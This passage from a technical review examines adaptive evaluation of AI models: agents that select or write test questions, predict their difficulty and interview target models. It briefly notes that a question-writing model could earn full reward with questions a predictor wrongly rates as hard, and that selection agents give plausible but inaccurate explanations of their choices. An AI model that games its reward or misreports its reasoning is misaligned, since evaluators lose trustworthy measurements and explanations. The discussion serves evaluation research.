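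The trap is possible, but this explanation of it is weak. How much each answer changes the estimate depends on the chance of success at the *estimated* ability, and Fisher selection keeps that chance near 50%. Every correct answer should therefore raise the estimate by a fair amount and make the next question harder. This is how the estimate recovered in the test record Weiss printed.

A more likely cause is the way AgentCAT updates its estimate, which the researchers also used with the Fisher formula. Under the published settings, one answer can move the estimate by at most 0.05 units, so a 20-question test can only partly correct an error of one unit, whichever questions it contains. That limit also makes it hard to see how a few early mistakes could lower the estimate much. A fair test of the trap would compare the two ways of choosing questions using an estimator that recalculates the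 estimate from all the answers after each question.

AgentCAT did much better than the formulas in a second experiment, on questions that the real students had mostly never seen. Its average error was 0.10, compared with 0.24 for Fisher selection, and its estimates correlated at 0.87 with the reference abilities, compared with 0.76. However, the simulated students supplied both the answers during the test and the longer set of answers that defined their reference abilities, so the experiment measures how well AgentCAT recovers the behaviour of its own simulation. On average, 98% of the questions had no real answer from the student to check against.

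AgentCAT's topic choices also suit students better than AI systems. Fisher selection changed topic after about 80% of questions and AgentCAT after 62%. Zhou and colleagues count the lower rate as an advantage because constant jumps can tire or confuse a student. In one test, AgentCAT stayed on word problems from questions 8 to 18. But a target model that gets each question in a fresh conversation is unaffected by changes of topic, and a long run on one topic leaves fewer questions for the rest of the subject.

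### Model choice against formula choice

*AutoJudger* (Ding, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison on AI systems. It is the only method in which an agent picks the question among the five adaptive selection methods that Ling and colleagues chose as representative in their survey. AutoJudger tests multimodal models, which accept both images and text.

Ding and colleagues calibrated question difficulties on 60 models, using the Rasch model, and tested 17 others. Each test starts with ten questions on varied subjects and then repeats four steps:

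1. Keep the unused questions that the target model has between a 20% and an 80% chance of answering correctly.
2. Shortlist the five whose content differs most from the questions already asked. A separate program measures the difference by turning each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Show the five to the agent, with their difficulties, the current ability estimate and a table of earlier results by topic. The agent picks one.
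4. Put the question to the target model and update the ability estimate.

The agent was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. The competing formula always picked the question whose difficulty was closest to the tested model's estimated ability, which in the Rasch model is the question with the most Fisher information. Each method used 5% of the questions in a benchmark. The table gives the percentage of pairs of models that each method ranked in the same order as the full benchmark. The last two rows come from a further experiment in which the agent still made the final choice, but from a different shortlist.

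| Method | AI2D | MMMU | MMT-Bench | SEEDBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 93.8 | 81.5 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Formula, closest difficulty | 89.7 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 91.9 |
| AutoJudger | 94.9 | 87.9 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| Agent, shortlist of closest difficulties | 95.6 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
| Agent, random shortlist | 91.2 | 83.8 | 91.2 | 89.0 |

AutoJudger beat the formula on three of the four benchmarks. Seventeen models make 136 pairs, so each pair accounts for about 0.7 percentage points. AutoJudger ordered five to eight more pairs correctly on the benchmarks where it won, and one or two fewer on SEEDBench. This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Ding and colleagues repeated each test five times and report very small margins of error, but the repeats used the same 17 models, so the margins do not show how the methods would compare on other models.

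The formula was also a weak baseline. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it ordered 88.1% of pairs correctly, slightly below the 88.5% for random samples, while AutoJudger reached 91.4%. Because it used a Rasch model, it could not avoid badly written questions, unlike the two-parameter formulas that Li and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues used. These experiments did not compare AutoJudger with a stronger formula of that kind.

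The measure of success also favours broad coverage, because the target was the ranking by accuracy on the whole benchmark, which includes many subjects. The formula, however, is designed to estimate a single general ability.

### Is it the agent or the shortlist?

AutoJudger uses a rule to spread candidate questions across subjects, and an agent then picks from those candidates. Either the rule or the agent could explain why AutoJudger does better than the formula.

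Ding and colleagues tried to measure the agent's contribution by removing it. The share of correctly ordered pairs fell by 2.6 points on AI2D, 5.4 on MMMU and 6.8 on MMT-Bench, and hardly changed on SEEDBench. But the version without the agent sampled from all questions in the 20% to 80% range, favoring those near the estimated ability, so it also lost the rule that spreads questions across subjects. The drop therefore reflects the combined effect of removing the agent and the rule.

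The last two rows of the table show how much the shortlist matters. When the agent chose from the five questions closest in difficulty, it did about 5 points worse on MMMU than with the varied shortlist, almost 10 points worse on MMT-Bench, and slightly better on AI2D. The results for this shortlist on MMT-Bench and SEEDBench are identical at all five reported test lengths, which looks like a copying error, so at least one of the two sets is doubtful. An agent that could find good coverage by itself should have depended less on the shortlist, although five questions of similar difficulty may not have offered it much variety.

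Letting the agent choose from ten shortlisted questions instead of five lowered results on all four benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that a longer list adds noise and makes the agent's input harder to handle. The additional questions were also more similar to those already asked, which may explain part of the drop.

Some of the evidence does favour the agent. On SEEDBench, a version with 32 billion parameters ordered 82.7% of pairs correctly using only 0.2% of the questions, an improvement of 3.3% over the original 7-billion-parameter version. Both versions used the same rules, so the better choices must have come from the larger model. Even the larger model is weak by the standards of late 2026, and a current frontier model might choose considerably better.

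Other parts of the agent's input made less difference. Hiding the images from it changed the order of at most three pairs on any benchmark. Removing its table of earlier results lowered the score on MMT-Bench but raised it on MMMU. The calibrated difficulties were more important. On MMMU, the agent did worse without them, even with difficulty labels written by people in their place, so it does not replace calibration.

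Ding and colleagues do not report an experiment that keeps the varied shortlist but replaces the agent's final choice with either a random pick or the question closest in difficulty. Such an experiment would show how much the agent's choice contributes. If the results hardly changed, an evaluator could get almost all of the benefit from a program that compares the meanings of questions, without calling an LLM for each choice.

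Formulas can improve coverage in other ways. She and Lin tested an adaptive method that measures several abilities and favors questions about the others once it has measured one well. But it needs past results to learn which abilities each question depends on, whereas an LLM can judge a new question's subject by reading it. The case for semantic selection is therefore strongest where there are few past results.

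### How informative is the chosen question?

A formula for choosing the next item comes with a mathematical guarantee, at least under ideal conditions. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) proves that under the Rasch model, choosing the item with the most Fisher information and re-estimating ability by maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal. As the test gets longer, its precision approaches the best any selection rule could achieve. The estimate also converges on the true ability. For the two-parameter model, the paper has to modify the selection rule to prove convergence.

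The guarantee assumes that the response model is right, the item parameters are known, and the test is long. It does not ensure that 20 questions will cover a subject or that one ability is enough to describe an AI system. But an LLM's choice of questions comes with no comparable guarantee. The LLM may pick a question because it sounds challenging or fills a gap in a list of topics, and neither makes the answer hard to predict.

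Guessing games are a simple way to test whether a model asks informative questions. Suppose the examiner must identify one of 16 equally likely objects with yes-or-no questions. A question that splits them into two groups of eight gives one bit of information, because either answer halves the possibilities. Asking whether it is one particular object gives only 0.34 bits on average, since the answer is usually no. This average is called expected information gain. A test item that the target model has an even chance of getting right is informative for the same reason as the even split.

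*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models playing games of this kind asked worse questions than they could have, and a 2026 study in which they lost track of what they had learned. The earlier studies used much weaker models than today's. The paper's solution is to train a language model to imitate a program that calculates the most informative question, but the training did not transfer to types of puzzle left out of it.

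Calculation can also help choose questions during the conversation. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) used a language model's predictions to estimate the expected information gain of possible questions, then asked the question with the highest estimate. This worked substantially better than prompting the model to ask a good question, both in 20 Questions and in finding out a user's preferences. Neither task measures an AI system's ability, but the result suggests that a model's knowledge is more useful when a formula makes the final choice of question.

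AutoJudger reverses that order by using rules to remove uninformative questions before the agent chooses from the rest. Under the Rasch model, a question with a 20% or 80% chance of success gives 64% of the maximum information. Even if the agent always chose the least informative question in that range, the test would need about one and a half times as many questions as an ideal one, provided that the difficulties and the ability estimate were accurate. AgentCAT's limits on difficulty have a similar effect. These rules let the LLM improve coverage but stop it from spending most of the test on uninformative questions.

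### Reasons given for a choice

An LLM can explain its choice of question in words, which may help an evaluator spot a neglected subject or a strange decision. Ding and colleagues present this as a major advantage of AutoJudger. When the Fisher formula is used to choose, the explanation is always that the question had the most information at the current estimate, but this is exact and anyone can check it.

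An LLM's explanation can be plausible without being accurate. In one example from Ding and colleagues, the agent picked an engineering question with a difficulty of −0.42 for a target model with an estimated ability of −1.09, and explained that the two matched closely. The values are 0.67 units apart, which gives the model a 34% chance of answering correctly. The question was still a reasonable choice because it provided about 90% of the maximum information. Reasoning from instructions that described the target model as a student, the agent also suggested that weak results on fashion and textiles might be a sign of disinterest.

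Zhou and colleagues report a worse mismatch, in which AgentCAT's selection agent in some cases concluded that a student's ability was too low but then chose a group of difficult questions. An evaluator should therefore check the agent's explanations against the recorded difficulties and results before relying on them.

### Planning a test without calibrated questions

An LLM has a clearer advantage when the evaluator has no calibrated item bank or has a question that no existing benchmark covers. *Open Evaluation Agent* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for evaluating image and video generators in these cases. Each image or clip can take minutes to generate, so a few extra LLM calls add relatively little to the total time.

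The user asks a question in ordinary language, such as how well a generator handles relationships between objects. A planning agent picks one aspect to examine, and a second agent prepares a few prompts for it. The generator produces images or videos from these prompts, and a scoring tool assesses them. The planning agent reads the results and either picks another aspect or writes a final answer. Tian and colleagues call this a propose, sample, evaluate and observe loop.

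They first tested the system on existing benchmarks, where the agents had to use the official prompts and scoring tools. For one aspect of video quality, the system needed about 24 videos and 6 to 24 minutes, compared with an average of 290 videos and 77 to 284 minutes for the standard benchmark. For images, it needed about 26 samples instead of 3,000. Evaluation was 11 to 13 times faster for video, and the speedup was larger for images.

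The results were much coarser than the benchmark scores. The researchers divided scores into five levels, from very low to very high, and checked whether the agent reached the same level as the full benchmark. With GPT-4o as the planner, the agent matched the benchmark's level in 44.8% of video trials and 53.8% of image trials. It was within one level in 81.3% of video trials and 96.3% of image trials.

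The second pair of figures is less impressive than it sounds. If the five levels were equally common, random guesses would be within one level 52% of the time, and always answering "moderate" would be within one level 60% of the time. The agent clearly beat both, but its results are not precise enough to separate similar generators. In ten trials with Stable Diffusion 3, for example, it never gave the right level for shape or texture.

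Planning did not eliminate the error that comes from a small sample. The agent was weakest on aspects such as human actions, scenes and colours, where the score is the percentage of videos that pass. With 25 results, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points. When Tian and colleagues raised the number of prompts to 30 for two generators, the share of results within one level rose by an average of 15 percentage points, but exact agreement rose by only 7.5.

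These experiments again use full benchmarks as the baseline. A fairer baseline would be a random sample of about 25 official prompts scored with the same tools. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the saving comes from good planning and how much from generating fewer videos.

The researchers also trained a small model to do the planning, using 10,042 recorded steps from earlier evaluations. It matched the full benchmark's level in 41.3% of trials on the four video generators that appeared in its training data, and in 31.1% on three that did not. An examiner trained on past tests may therefore be worse at choosing questions or interpreting results with a new kind of target.

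The system's most distinctive use is for open-ended requests, where it writes its own prompts. When asked about relationships between objects, it began with two objects in simple positions, then tried three or more, and then strange and imaginative arrangements. The generator handled the common cases but missed details such as a leaf in a bird's beak or a ladder that should have reached the ground. No one could have used a Fisher formula to plan this test, because no one had calibrated the prompts or defined a scale for the ability.

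The outcome is a description of strengths and weaknesses, with no ability estimate or standard error. The planning agent also decides when to stop, and Tian and colleagues warn that it can stop too early, repeat itself or fail to stop. They limit the number of rounds and make the agent justify stopping. The limit controls the cost, but a justification does not show how likely another 25 samples are to change the conclusion. An evaluator who needs that information can use the agent's findings to decide what to test, then measure it on a larger set of prompts chosen in advance.

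## Writing new questions at the right difficulty

An examiner that selects from a question bank is limited to the questions in it. Even the hardest questions in the medical bank that Zheng and colleagues used were too easy for OpenAI's o1, and the same happens with whole benchmarks as models get stronger. Wang, Tong and colleagues report in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) that five recent agents passed between 68% and 89% of 100 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for AI agents that operate desktop software. They also estimate that OSWorld's tasks use less than 20% of the features in the programs it covers, so the benchmark has gaps in subject as well as in difficulty. Questions can also leak into training data, and a model may then answer correctly from memory.

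A language model can write the missing questions, but it can get their difficulty wrong in two ways. A question may miss the difficulty that the examiner asked for, which does little harm as long as the examiner finds out the true difficulty afterwards. With a discrimination of 1, a question that is one unit too hard still carries 79% of the maximum information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes 57 such questions instead of 45. It is much worse if the examiner uses a wrong difficulty to estimate ability. If every new question is half a unit harder than its label, the ability estimate comes out half a unit too low, however long the test is.

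### Building a repair task to order

SecProbe, Luo and colleagues' September 2026 test of coding agents, generates whole software projects with security flaws for the agents to find and repair. Each agent is a model combined with a harness, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files.

1. Write a varied first batch of 150 tasks and try them on a calibration pool of twelve agents (six models, each in two harnesses).
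2. Fit the two-parameter model to all the results so far.
3. Find the ability level with the largest information gap.
4. Make that level the target difficulty. Set the target discrimination at the upper quartile of earlier tasks near that level.
5. Use an existing task if one is close to the target. Otherwise, have a team of LLM agents build one.
6. Admit the new task only if it passes a set of automatic checks, try it on the calibration pool, and return to step 2.

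The information gap at ability θ is

G(θ) = w(θ) / (ε + I(θ))

where w(θ) is the expected share of agents within half a unit of θ, I(θ) is the total information that the existing tasks provide there, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose 30% of the agents are near ability 0, where the tasks provide 20 units of information, and 20% are near ability 1, where they provide 5. The gaps are 0.015 and 0.04, so the next tasks should have a difficulty of about 1, even though fewer agents are at that level. The loop stops when the largest gap falls below 15% of its starting value.

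SecProbe controls a task's difficulty through twelve numerical settings, such as the minimum number of files, flaws and hidden tests, rather than simply asking an LLM for a task of difficulty 1. A rough statistical model, initially fitted to the first batch of tasks, predicts a task's difficulty and discrimination from these settings, the type of flaw and the type of software. SecProbe picks the combination whose predicted values are closest to the target, and refits the model after every batch.

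Five specialist agents then build the task. One researches the type of flaw, one designs the project, one plans the tests, one writes the code, and one reviews the result. The reviewer only advises, and a fixed program decides whether to admit the task. A reference repair must score exactly 100 on the hidden tests, while the flawed project must work normally but score between 15 and 75. The program also weakens the reference repair in several ways and checks that the hidden tests detect each change. If a task fails, the agents have up to ten rounds to fix it, and they may not weaken the tests.

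These checks address two common sources of error in new questions. The reference repair proves that the task has a solution, so an agent can't fail because the task is impossible. The weakened repairs show that the tests can catch at least some incomplete answers. Security experts reviewed a selection of the tasks and accepted 92% of them. However, an expert judged that 8 of 100 repairs that had passed the tests were incomplete.

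The later batches contained 80, 50, 40 and 33 tasks, which brought the total to 353. Luo and colleagues then ran nine models on all of them, again in two harnesses. The best agent, GLM-5.3 in a harness called Terminus-2, passed 28.3% of the tasks, and the weakest agents passed fewer than 12%.

### Two measures of the saving

Luo and colleagues compared adaptive writing with two alternatives that started from the same 150 tasks and used the same checks. One wrote further tasks at random, and the other, which they call one-shot synthesis, wrote them without feedback from the results. Adaptive writing needed 244 tasks to shrink the largest information gap to 30% of its starting value, while random writing needed 328 and one-shot synthesis needed 346. Excluding the first 150, adaptive writing needed 94 new tasks, roughly half as many as random writing (178) or one-shot synthesis (196).

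However, SecProbe chooses its tasks to reduce the information gap, and the other two methods don't use it. The result confirms that feedback can steer how tasks are written, but not that the resulting scores are more accurate, although Luo and colleagues report in their summary that ability estimates were comparable with 29.5% fewer tasks (244 instead of 346).

A second experiment measured errors in the ability estimates. The researchers built and calibrated the pool with six of the models, then tested the other three. All methods began with the same 20 tasks. Choosing the rest by Fisher information took 140 tasks to bring the typical error down to 0.15, compared with 181 for random choice and 194 for a fixed order. This is better evidence because the tested models had no part in building the pool. The reduction of 23% to 28% in the number of tasks is close to the reduction of about a third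 from using formulas on other benchmarks.

But the experiment only compared ways of choosing tasks, since all three methods drew on the same finished pool. It cannot show whether adaptive writing produced a better pool than random writing would have. To find that out, the researchers would need to build one pool each way and compare how accurately the two measure new models.

The reported errors are also too small, because they were measured against each agent's estimated ability on all 353 tasks. A test of 181 tasks supplies about half the answers behind that estimate, and a test of all 353 would show zero error. The full estimate is also imprecise. If a typical task has a discrimination of 1 and a pass rate of 20%, its standard error is about 0.13.

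### Did the tasks reach the intended level?

The pass rates suggest that many tasks came out too hard. Luo and colleagues aimed the 203 tasks written after the first batch at the ability levels of the calibration agents. None of these tasks was meant to be above the best agent's level, so it should have passed at least half of them, or about 102. It passed 100 tasks in the whole pool of 353. Even if it failed all of the first 150, it passed slightly less than half of the later ones, and it probably passed far fewer. One possible reason is that every project must contain at least three flaws and 14 files, so SecProbe may be unable to write a very easy task.

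Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers wrote 30 sets of tasks, each with an Easy, a Medium and a Hard version of the same kind of project, and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted every version five times. It passed 44.0% of its attempts at the Easy versions, 27.3% at Medium and 13.3% at Hard. The settings clearly change the difficulty in the right direction, and Easy and Hard differ by about 1.6 units on the ability scale. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the second-best model in the study, still failed more than half of its attempts at the Easy tasks.

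In 73.3% of the sets, all three versions came out in the requested order. SecProbe may control difficulty better than this figure suggests, because five attempts give only a rough pass rate and chance could have scrambled several of the other sets. But ordering three versions is easier than hitting a specific difficulty, and Luo and colleagues do not report how far the finished tasks were from their targets.

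### Tasks that follow one agent's limits

CUA-SEE, the November 2026 system by Wang, Tong and colleagues, adapts to one agent at a time, much as Binet's psychologist adapted to each child. It writes a harder variant of a task when the agent clearly passes and an easier one when the agent clearly fails. If the result is ambiguous, for instance because the agent ran out of steps, the system simplifies the task or repeats the test.

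CUA-SEE rates each task from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of demand, such as precision and scale (the number of objects to change), instead of estimating difficulty from results. Changing one object rates 0 for scale, and changing more than twelve rates 5. Because the ratings come from a written rubric and describe the task, the step from 2 to 3 may not be as big as the step from 3 to 4, and a 3 for precision may not be as hard as a 3 for scale. The output shows where an agent begins to fail, which a developer may find more useful than a single number, but it doesn't provide an ability estimate with a standard error.

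The system also updates a shared benchmark for all agents. Wang, Tong and colleagues rewrote the 100 OSWorld tasks four times and tested five agents on each version. The average score fell from 60.6 in the first rewritten round to 47.5 in the fourth, and the average run grew from 27.4 steps to 39.3. (The original tasks used different scoring programs, so their scores are not comparable.)

Harder tasks are not always more informative. The scores above include partial credit, and the share of tasks that agents fully completed fell from 36% to 16%. If only full completion counts, P(1 − P) at those average rates drops from 0.23 to 0.14. With partial credit, the gap between the best and worst agents was about 9 points in the first round and 10 in the fourth, so the harder tasks separated them hardly any better. Wang, Tong and colleagues report that the tasks became more informative, using 4p(1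 − p), where p is the agents' average score on a task. But that measure reaches its maximum even when every agent earns half the credit, and therefore the task doesn't distinguish between them.

Part of the added difficulty may just be that the tasks take more steps. Agents were limited to 50 steps, and Qwen-3.7-Plus averaged 47 in the last round, so many of its runs must have ended at or near the limit.

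An LLM also writes the program that checks each new task. In 400 runs by one agent, these programs agreed with human judges 84% of the time. A wrong verdict does extra harm in an adaptive test because it also shifts the difficulty of the next task in the wrong direction.

### Writing many questions and keeping a few

Generative evolving testing (GETA), which dates from 2024, was a forerunner of both systems. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Raising the Bar* to measure how reliably a language model avoids biased, unethical and toxic answers. A response counts as correct if it conforms to human values, so θ in this test represents a tendency rather than a skill.

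GETA is designed to work even though its question writer, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, often misses the target difficulty. In each of ten rounds, the writer produces 100 new questions for each of the eight models tested. All eight models answer every question, and GETA estimates the questions' difficulties from those answers. Only the ten questions closest to a model's target difficulty count towards that model's score. GETA also trains the writer on questions that miss the target by a wide margin, which helps it write questions at difficulties outside the range of the original ones.

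This avoids relying on predicted difficulty, but it takes a lot of answers. With eight models, ten rounds and 100 new questions per model in each round, there are 8,000 questions. Putting each one to all eight models makes 64,000 model-question pairs, of which only about 800 count towards a score.

Jiang and colleagues checked GETA's scores against public safety leaderboards and two sets of questions that GETA had not used. The overall agreement was 0.875, on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.859 when they replaced the question writer with a fixed bank, although the fixed bank did slightly better on unfamiliar kinds of questions. With only eight models, a difference of 0.016 is weak evidence that new questions improved the measurement, but they still protect against leaks. Replacing GETA's statistical estimation method with ordinary maximum likelihood lowered the overall agreement much further,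 to 0.488.

Some systems write questions without estimating difficulty. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 78 skills and write 8,529 problems. Their adaptive method chooses which skill to test next, and the target model's score for a skill is the percentage of problems it answers correctly. A low score may therefore mean that the target model is weak at the skill, or that o4-mini wrote harder problems for that skill.

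### Asking a language model how hard a question is

The simplest way to set a question's difficulty is to ask a language model for a hard question and label the result "hard". JudgeAgent, a system that interviews models, uses three difficulty levels. Such labels are useful only if language models can judge difficulty, and most studies of this ability have looked at difficulty for people rather than for models.

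In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The models were given the correct answers, so they didn't have to solve the questions. The average rank correlation between their ratings and difficulty data from real test-takers was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. It was lowest for medicine (0.13) and highest for SAT mathematics (0.41). GPT-4.1 did best overall with 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34.

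The models' ratings were closer to each other than to the human data, so averaging the ratings of many models doesn't remove the error. Averaging several ratings from GPT-5 alone did help. When the researchers asked it to rate each question in four ways, including as a weak, an average and a strong student, the combined ratings correlated with the human data at 0.47.

In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4 called 92% of the medium questions easy and recognised fewer than 5% of the hard ones. GPT-5 labelled no questions hard. The researchers suspect that very capable models miss what students find difficult because the models find nearly everything easy. They advise caution about using such models to write questions at a chosen difficulty. A model that calls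 medium questions easy may well write a hard question when asked for a medium one.

The best LLM in the study, GPT-4.1, scored 0.578 on a measure of agreement that penalises large mistakes more heavily than small ones. ConvBERT, a much smaller and older kind of model that the researchers trained on questions with known difficulties, scored 0.625. The gap between the two means little, because the test set had only 217 questions and GPT-4.1's score dropped to 0.447 under a different randomness setting. The results do show that a general LLM has no clear advantage over a smaller specialised model when labelled questions are available.

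GPT-5 ranked the questions by difficulty about as well as the older GPT-4o did (a correlation of 0.457 against 0.453), but its agreement score was only half as high because it rated almost all of them too low. An examiner could correct a consistent shift like this by having the model rate a few questions of known difficulty, but that would not fix a poor ranking.

### Hard for people and hard for models

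Even a perfect prediction of difficulty for people would be a poor guide to difficulty for AI systems. Li, Chen and colleagues also had their 21 models answer the questions and fitted a Rasch model to the results. The resulting difficulties had correlations of 0.13 to 0.39 with those for people. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models answered 70% of the hardest third of the questions correctly. A test designer who relied on data from medical students would label these questions hard but learn almost nothing about a modern model from them.

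*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, also found that difficulty for humans only partly matches difficulty for models. Models did better on puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three human attempts had failed to solve.

This is also a reason to be careful with the negative results above. A model that misjudges what students find hard might still predict which questions are hard for other models. Li, Chen and colleagues tested something close to this by checking whether a model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it got wrong. Given one question the model missed and one it answered correctly, the missed question had the higher rating 56% of the time on average, and 67% for GPT-5. Guessing would give 50%. But the models were rating difficulty for students, and a model asked directly about its own chances of answering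 correctly might do better.

*Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) measured how difficult questions with short factual answers were for AI models by counting how many of ten language models answered each one correctly. Llama 3.3 70B predicted this difficulty poorly when asked to rate the questions, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.43 on four datasets.

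Their own method asks the model for a list of wrong answers and a score for how plausible each one is. If many wrong answers are about equally plausible, the question is probably hard. The researchers turn the scores into shares that add up to 1 and calculate their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, then divide by the maximum possible value:

difficulty = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ N

where pᵢ is the share of wrong answer i and N is the number of wrong answers. Four equally plausible wrong answers give a difficulty of 1. If one of them has 85% of the plausibility and the others have 5% each, the result is 0.42. The full method also lowers the scores of very famous answers, which models tend to suggest first.

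This gave correlations between 0.62 and 0.96. Mozafari and colleagues grouped the questions by how many models had answered correctly, then correlated that number with each group's average predicted difficulty. Averaging hides the errors on individual questions, so the correlations make the predictions look more accurate than they are. The method clearly captures some of what makes questions difficult for models, but an adaptive test needs a difficulty for each question, and these correlations don't measure how accurate those individual predictions are.

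### Predicting difficulty from earlier answers

An examiner with a large record of models' answers can use it to train a predictor of question difficulty. Truong and colleagues convert each question's text into a list of numbers and train a predictor to estimate difficulty from them, fitting it so that the estimates best explain which models answered which questions correctly. They report that this works about as well as ordinary calibration and costs much less. This approach is the most directly relevant here because its difficulty estimates are based on AI systems' answers from the start.

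The question writer's training relies heavily on the predictor, which estimates the difficulty of each question the writer produces. The closer that estimate is to the requested difficulty, the higher the writer's reward. No target model has to answer the question, so the writer can earn a perfect reward with questions that the predictor wrongly rates as difficult. The predictor also receives information about which dataset a question belongs to, so some of its accuracy may come from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Those differences would be of little help in rating a question that belongs to no benchmark.

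A question's discrimination is probably even harder to predict than its difficulty. *Response-free item difficulty modelling for multiple-choice items with fine-tuned transformers* (2026) explains that discrimination depends on how the chance of success changes across the whole range of ability, and that even calibration from real answers usually estimates it less precisely than it estimates difficulty.

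A weak prediction can still be a starting point. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) points out that calibration can combine a prediction with a few real answers. If the difficulties in a question bank have a standard deviation of 1, a prediction that correlates with them at r reduces the variance of the uncertainty about a question's difficulty from 1 to 1 − r². Information is one over the variance, so the prediction adds r²/(1 − r²) units. A trial answer adds at most 0.25 units about the question's difficulty, for the same reason that it adds at most 0.25 about the model's ability.

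| Correlation of the prediction with true difficulty | Remaining standard deviation | Worth about this many trial answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.28 (average LLM in Li, Chen and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 0.44 (best LLM in Li, Chen and colleagues) | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.63 (ConvBERT in Wang, Jiao and colleagues) | 0.78 | 3 |
| 0.90 (hypothetical) | 0.44 | 17 |

The first three correlations concern difficulty for people and are rank correlations, so the table is only a rough guide. But it suggests that an LLM's estimate of a question's difficulty is about as informative as one suitable model's attempt at it.

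### Trying new questions on other models

Trial answers are the most dependable source of difficulty estimates, but an examiner can collect only a limited number. The Rasch model treats ability and difficulty symmetrically, so if it takes 45 well-matched questions to estimate a model's ability with a standard error of 0.3, it takes 45 well-matched models to estimate a question's difficulty that precisely. SecProbe used twelve agents, which gives a standard error of 0.58 at best, and probably more because pairs of agents shared the same model. Even 0.58 is not much smaller than the gap of about 0.7 units between SecProbe's Easy and Medium tasks.

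The trials also account for most of the cost. Building a SecProbe task costs about $0.64. Luo and colleagues budgeted about $5,000 to run 18 agents on all 353 tasks, or roughly $0.79 per attempt. At that rate, trying a new task on twelve agents costs over $9, about 15 times as much as building it.

Random errors in difficulty partly cancel out. If 45 questions each have an independent error of 0.58, their average error is only about 0.09, which raises a standard error of 0.3 to about 0.31. Errors in discrimination are a bigger problem, because an examiner seeking the most informative questions will tend to pick those whose discrimination it has overestimated. Luo and colleagues allow for this uncertainty when they select tasks for new models.

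Errors that all the new questions share do not cancel out. They can arise when the trial models resemble each other but differ from the target model. They can also arise when one LLM writes all the questions in a style that suits models in its own family, a problem called generator self-bias.

Trials on existing models are least informative for the hardest questions, which are the ones most needed to test a strong model. If every available model fails a new question, the results can't show whether it is very hard or flawed. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, tried 3,173 questions on 32 models and found 190 that more than 90% of the models got wrong. Human reviewers rejected 41 of these, usually because statistical sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. An examiner that searches for hard questions will therefore collect flawed ones too, unless it has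 independent proof of the right answer. SecProbe gets this proof from its reference repairs. If no program can check the answer to a question, a person may have to check it.

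## Interviewing a model with follow-up questions

An interview is a test in which later questions depend on the content of earlier answers. An ordinary adaptive test chooses each question using only the scores of earlier answers, so two target models that miss the same question for different reasons get the same next question. An interviewer can instead ask one model to explain what the problem means and the other to check its arithmetic.

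*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (Bai, Ying and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this method. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 questions and graded the answers of eight models. It then wrote a follow-up question for each of 1,000 answers that had earned full marks. When Flan-T5 correctly named silicon as the main material in semiconductor devices, GPT-4 asked what advantages silicon has, and Flan-T5 answered incorrectly. The models received each follow-up without the earlier exchange.

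LLaMA-65B earned full marks on 62.9% of the original questions and 53.2% of the follow-ups. Bai and colleagues conclude that the weaker models struggled once the questions became more complicated. That may be true, but the follow-ups weren't needed to show it, because LLaMA-65B earned full marks on only 48.1% of the original questions that called for analysis, such as weighing advantages.

### Hints that stop short of the answer

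Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, built a fuller conversation, with GPT-4o as the interviewer.

1. Rewrite a benchmark question. Every target model gets the same rewritten version.
2. Put it to the target model and grade the answer and the reasoning against a reference solution.
3. If the answer is wrong, give a hint without revealing the solution and let the model try again. The hints become more specific after each failure.
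4. Ask a follow-up. After a correct answer in mathematics, it asks the model to justify a step. After a failure, it asks about the concept or the reading of the problem that seems to have caused the error.
5. At the end, write a report with scores, common types of error and a summary of strengths and weaknesses.

The table shows the share of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset that each model had solved after each attempt. All six models are from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's. The last column is calculated from the others.

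| Target model | First attempt | Second | Third | First-attempt failures solved by the third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.444 | 0.566 | 0.636 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.303 | 0.429 | 0.483 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.254 | 0.436 | 0.552 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.128 | 0.217 | 0.300 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.088 | 0.222 | 0.348 | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.082 | 0.236 | 0.346 | 29% |

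Kim and colleagues point out that models with poor first attempts improved a lot. GPT-3.5 gained 26 points, compared with 19 for GPT-4o, but it had far more failures to repair and repaired a smaller share of them.

The extra attempts did not make the test better at separating models. The standard deviation between the six models' scores changed little, from 0.144 at the first attempt to 0.134 at the third, but the scores became noisier. When the researchers repeated the MATH interviews five times with three of the models, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.036 to 0.058.

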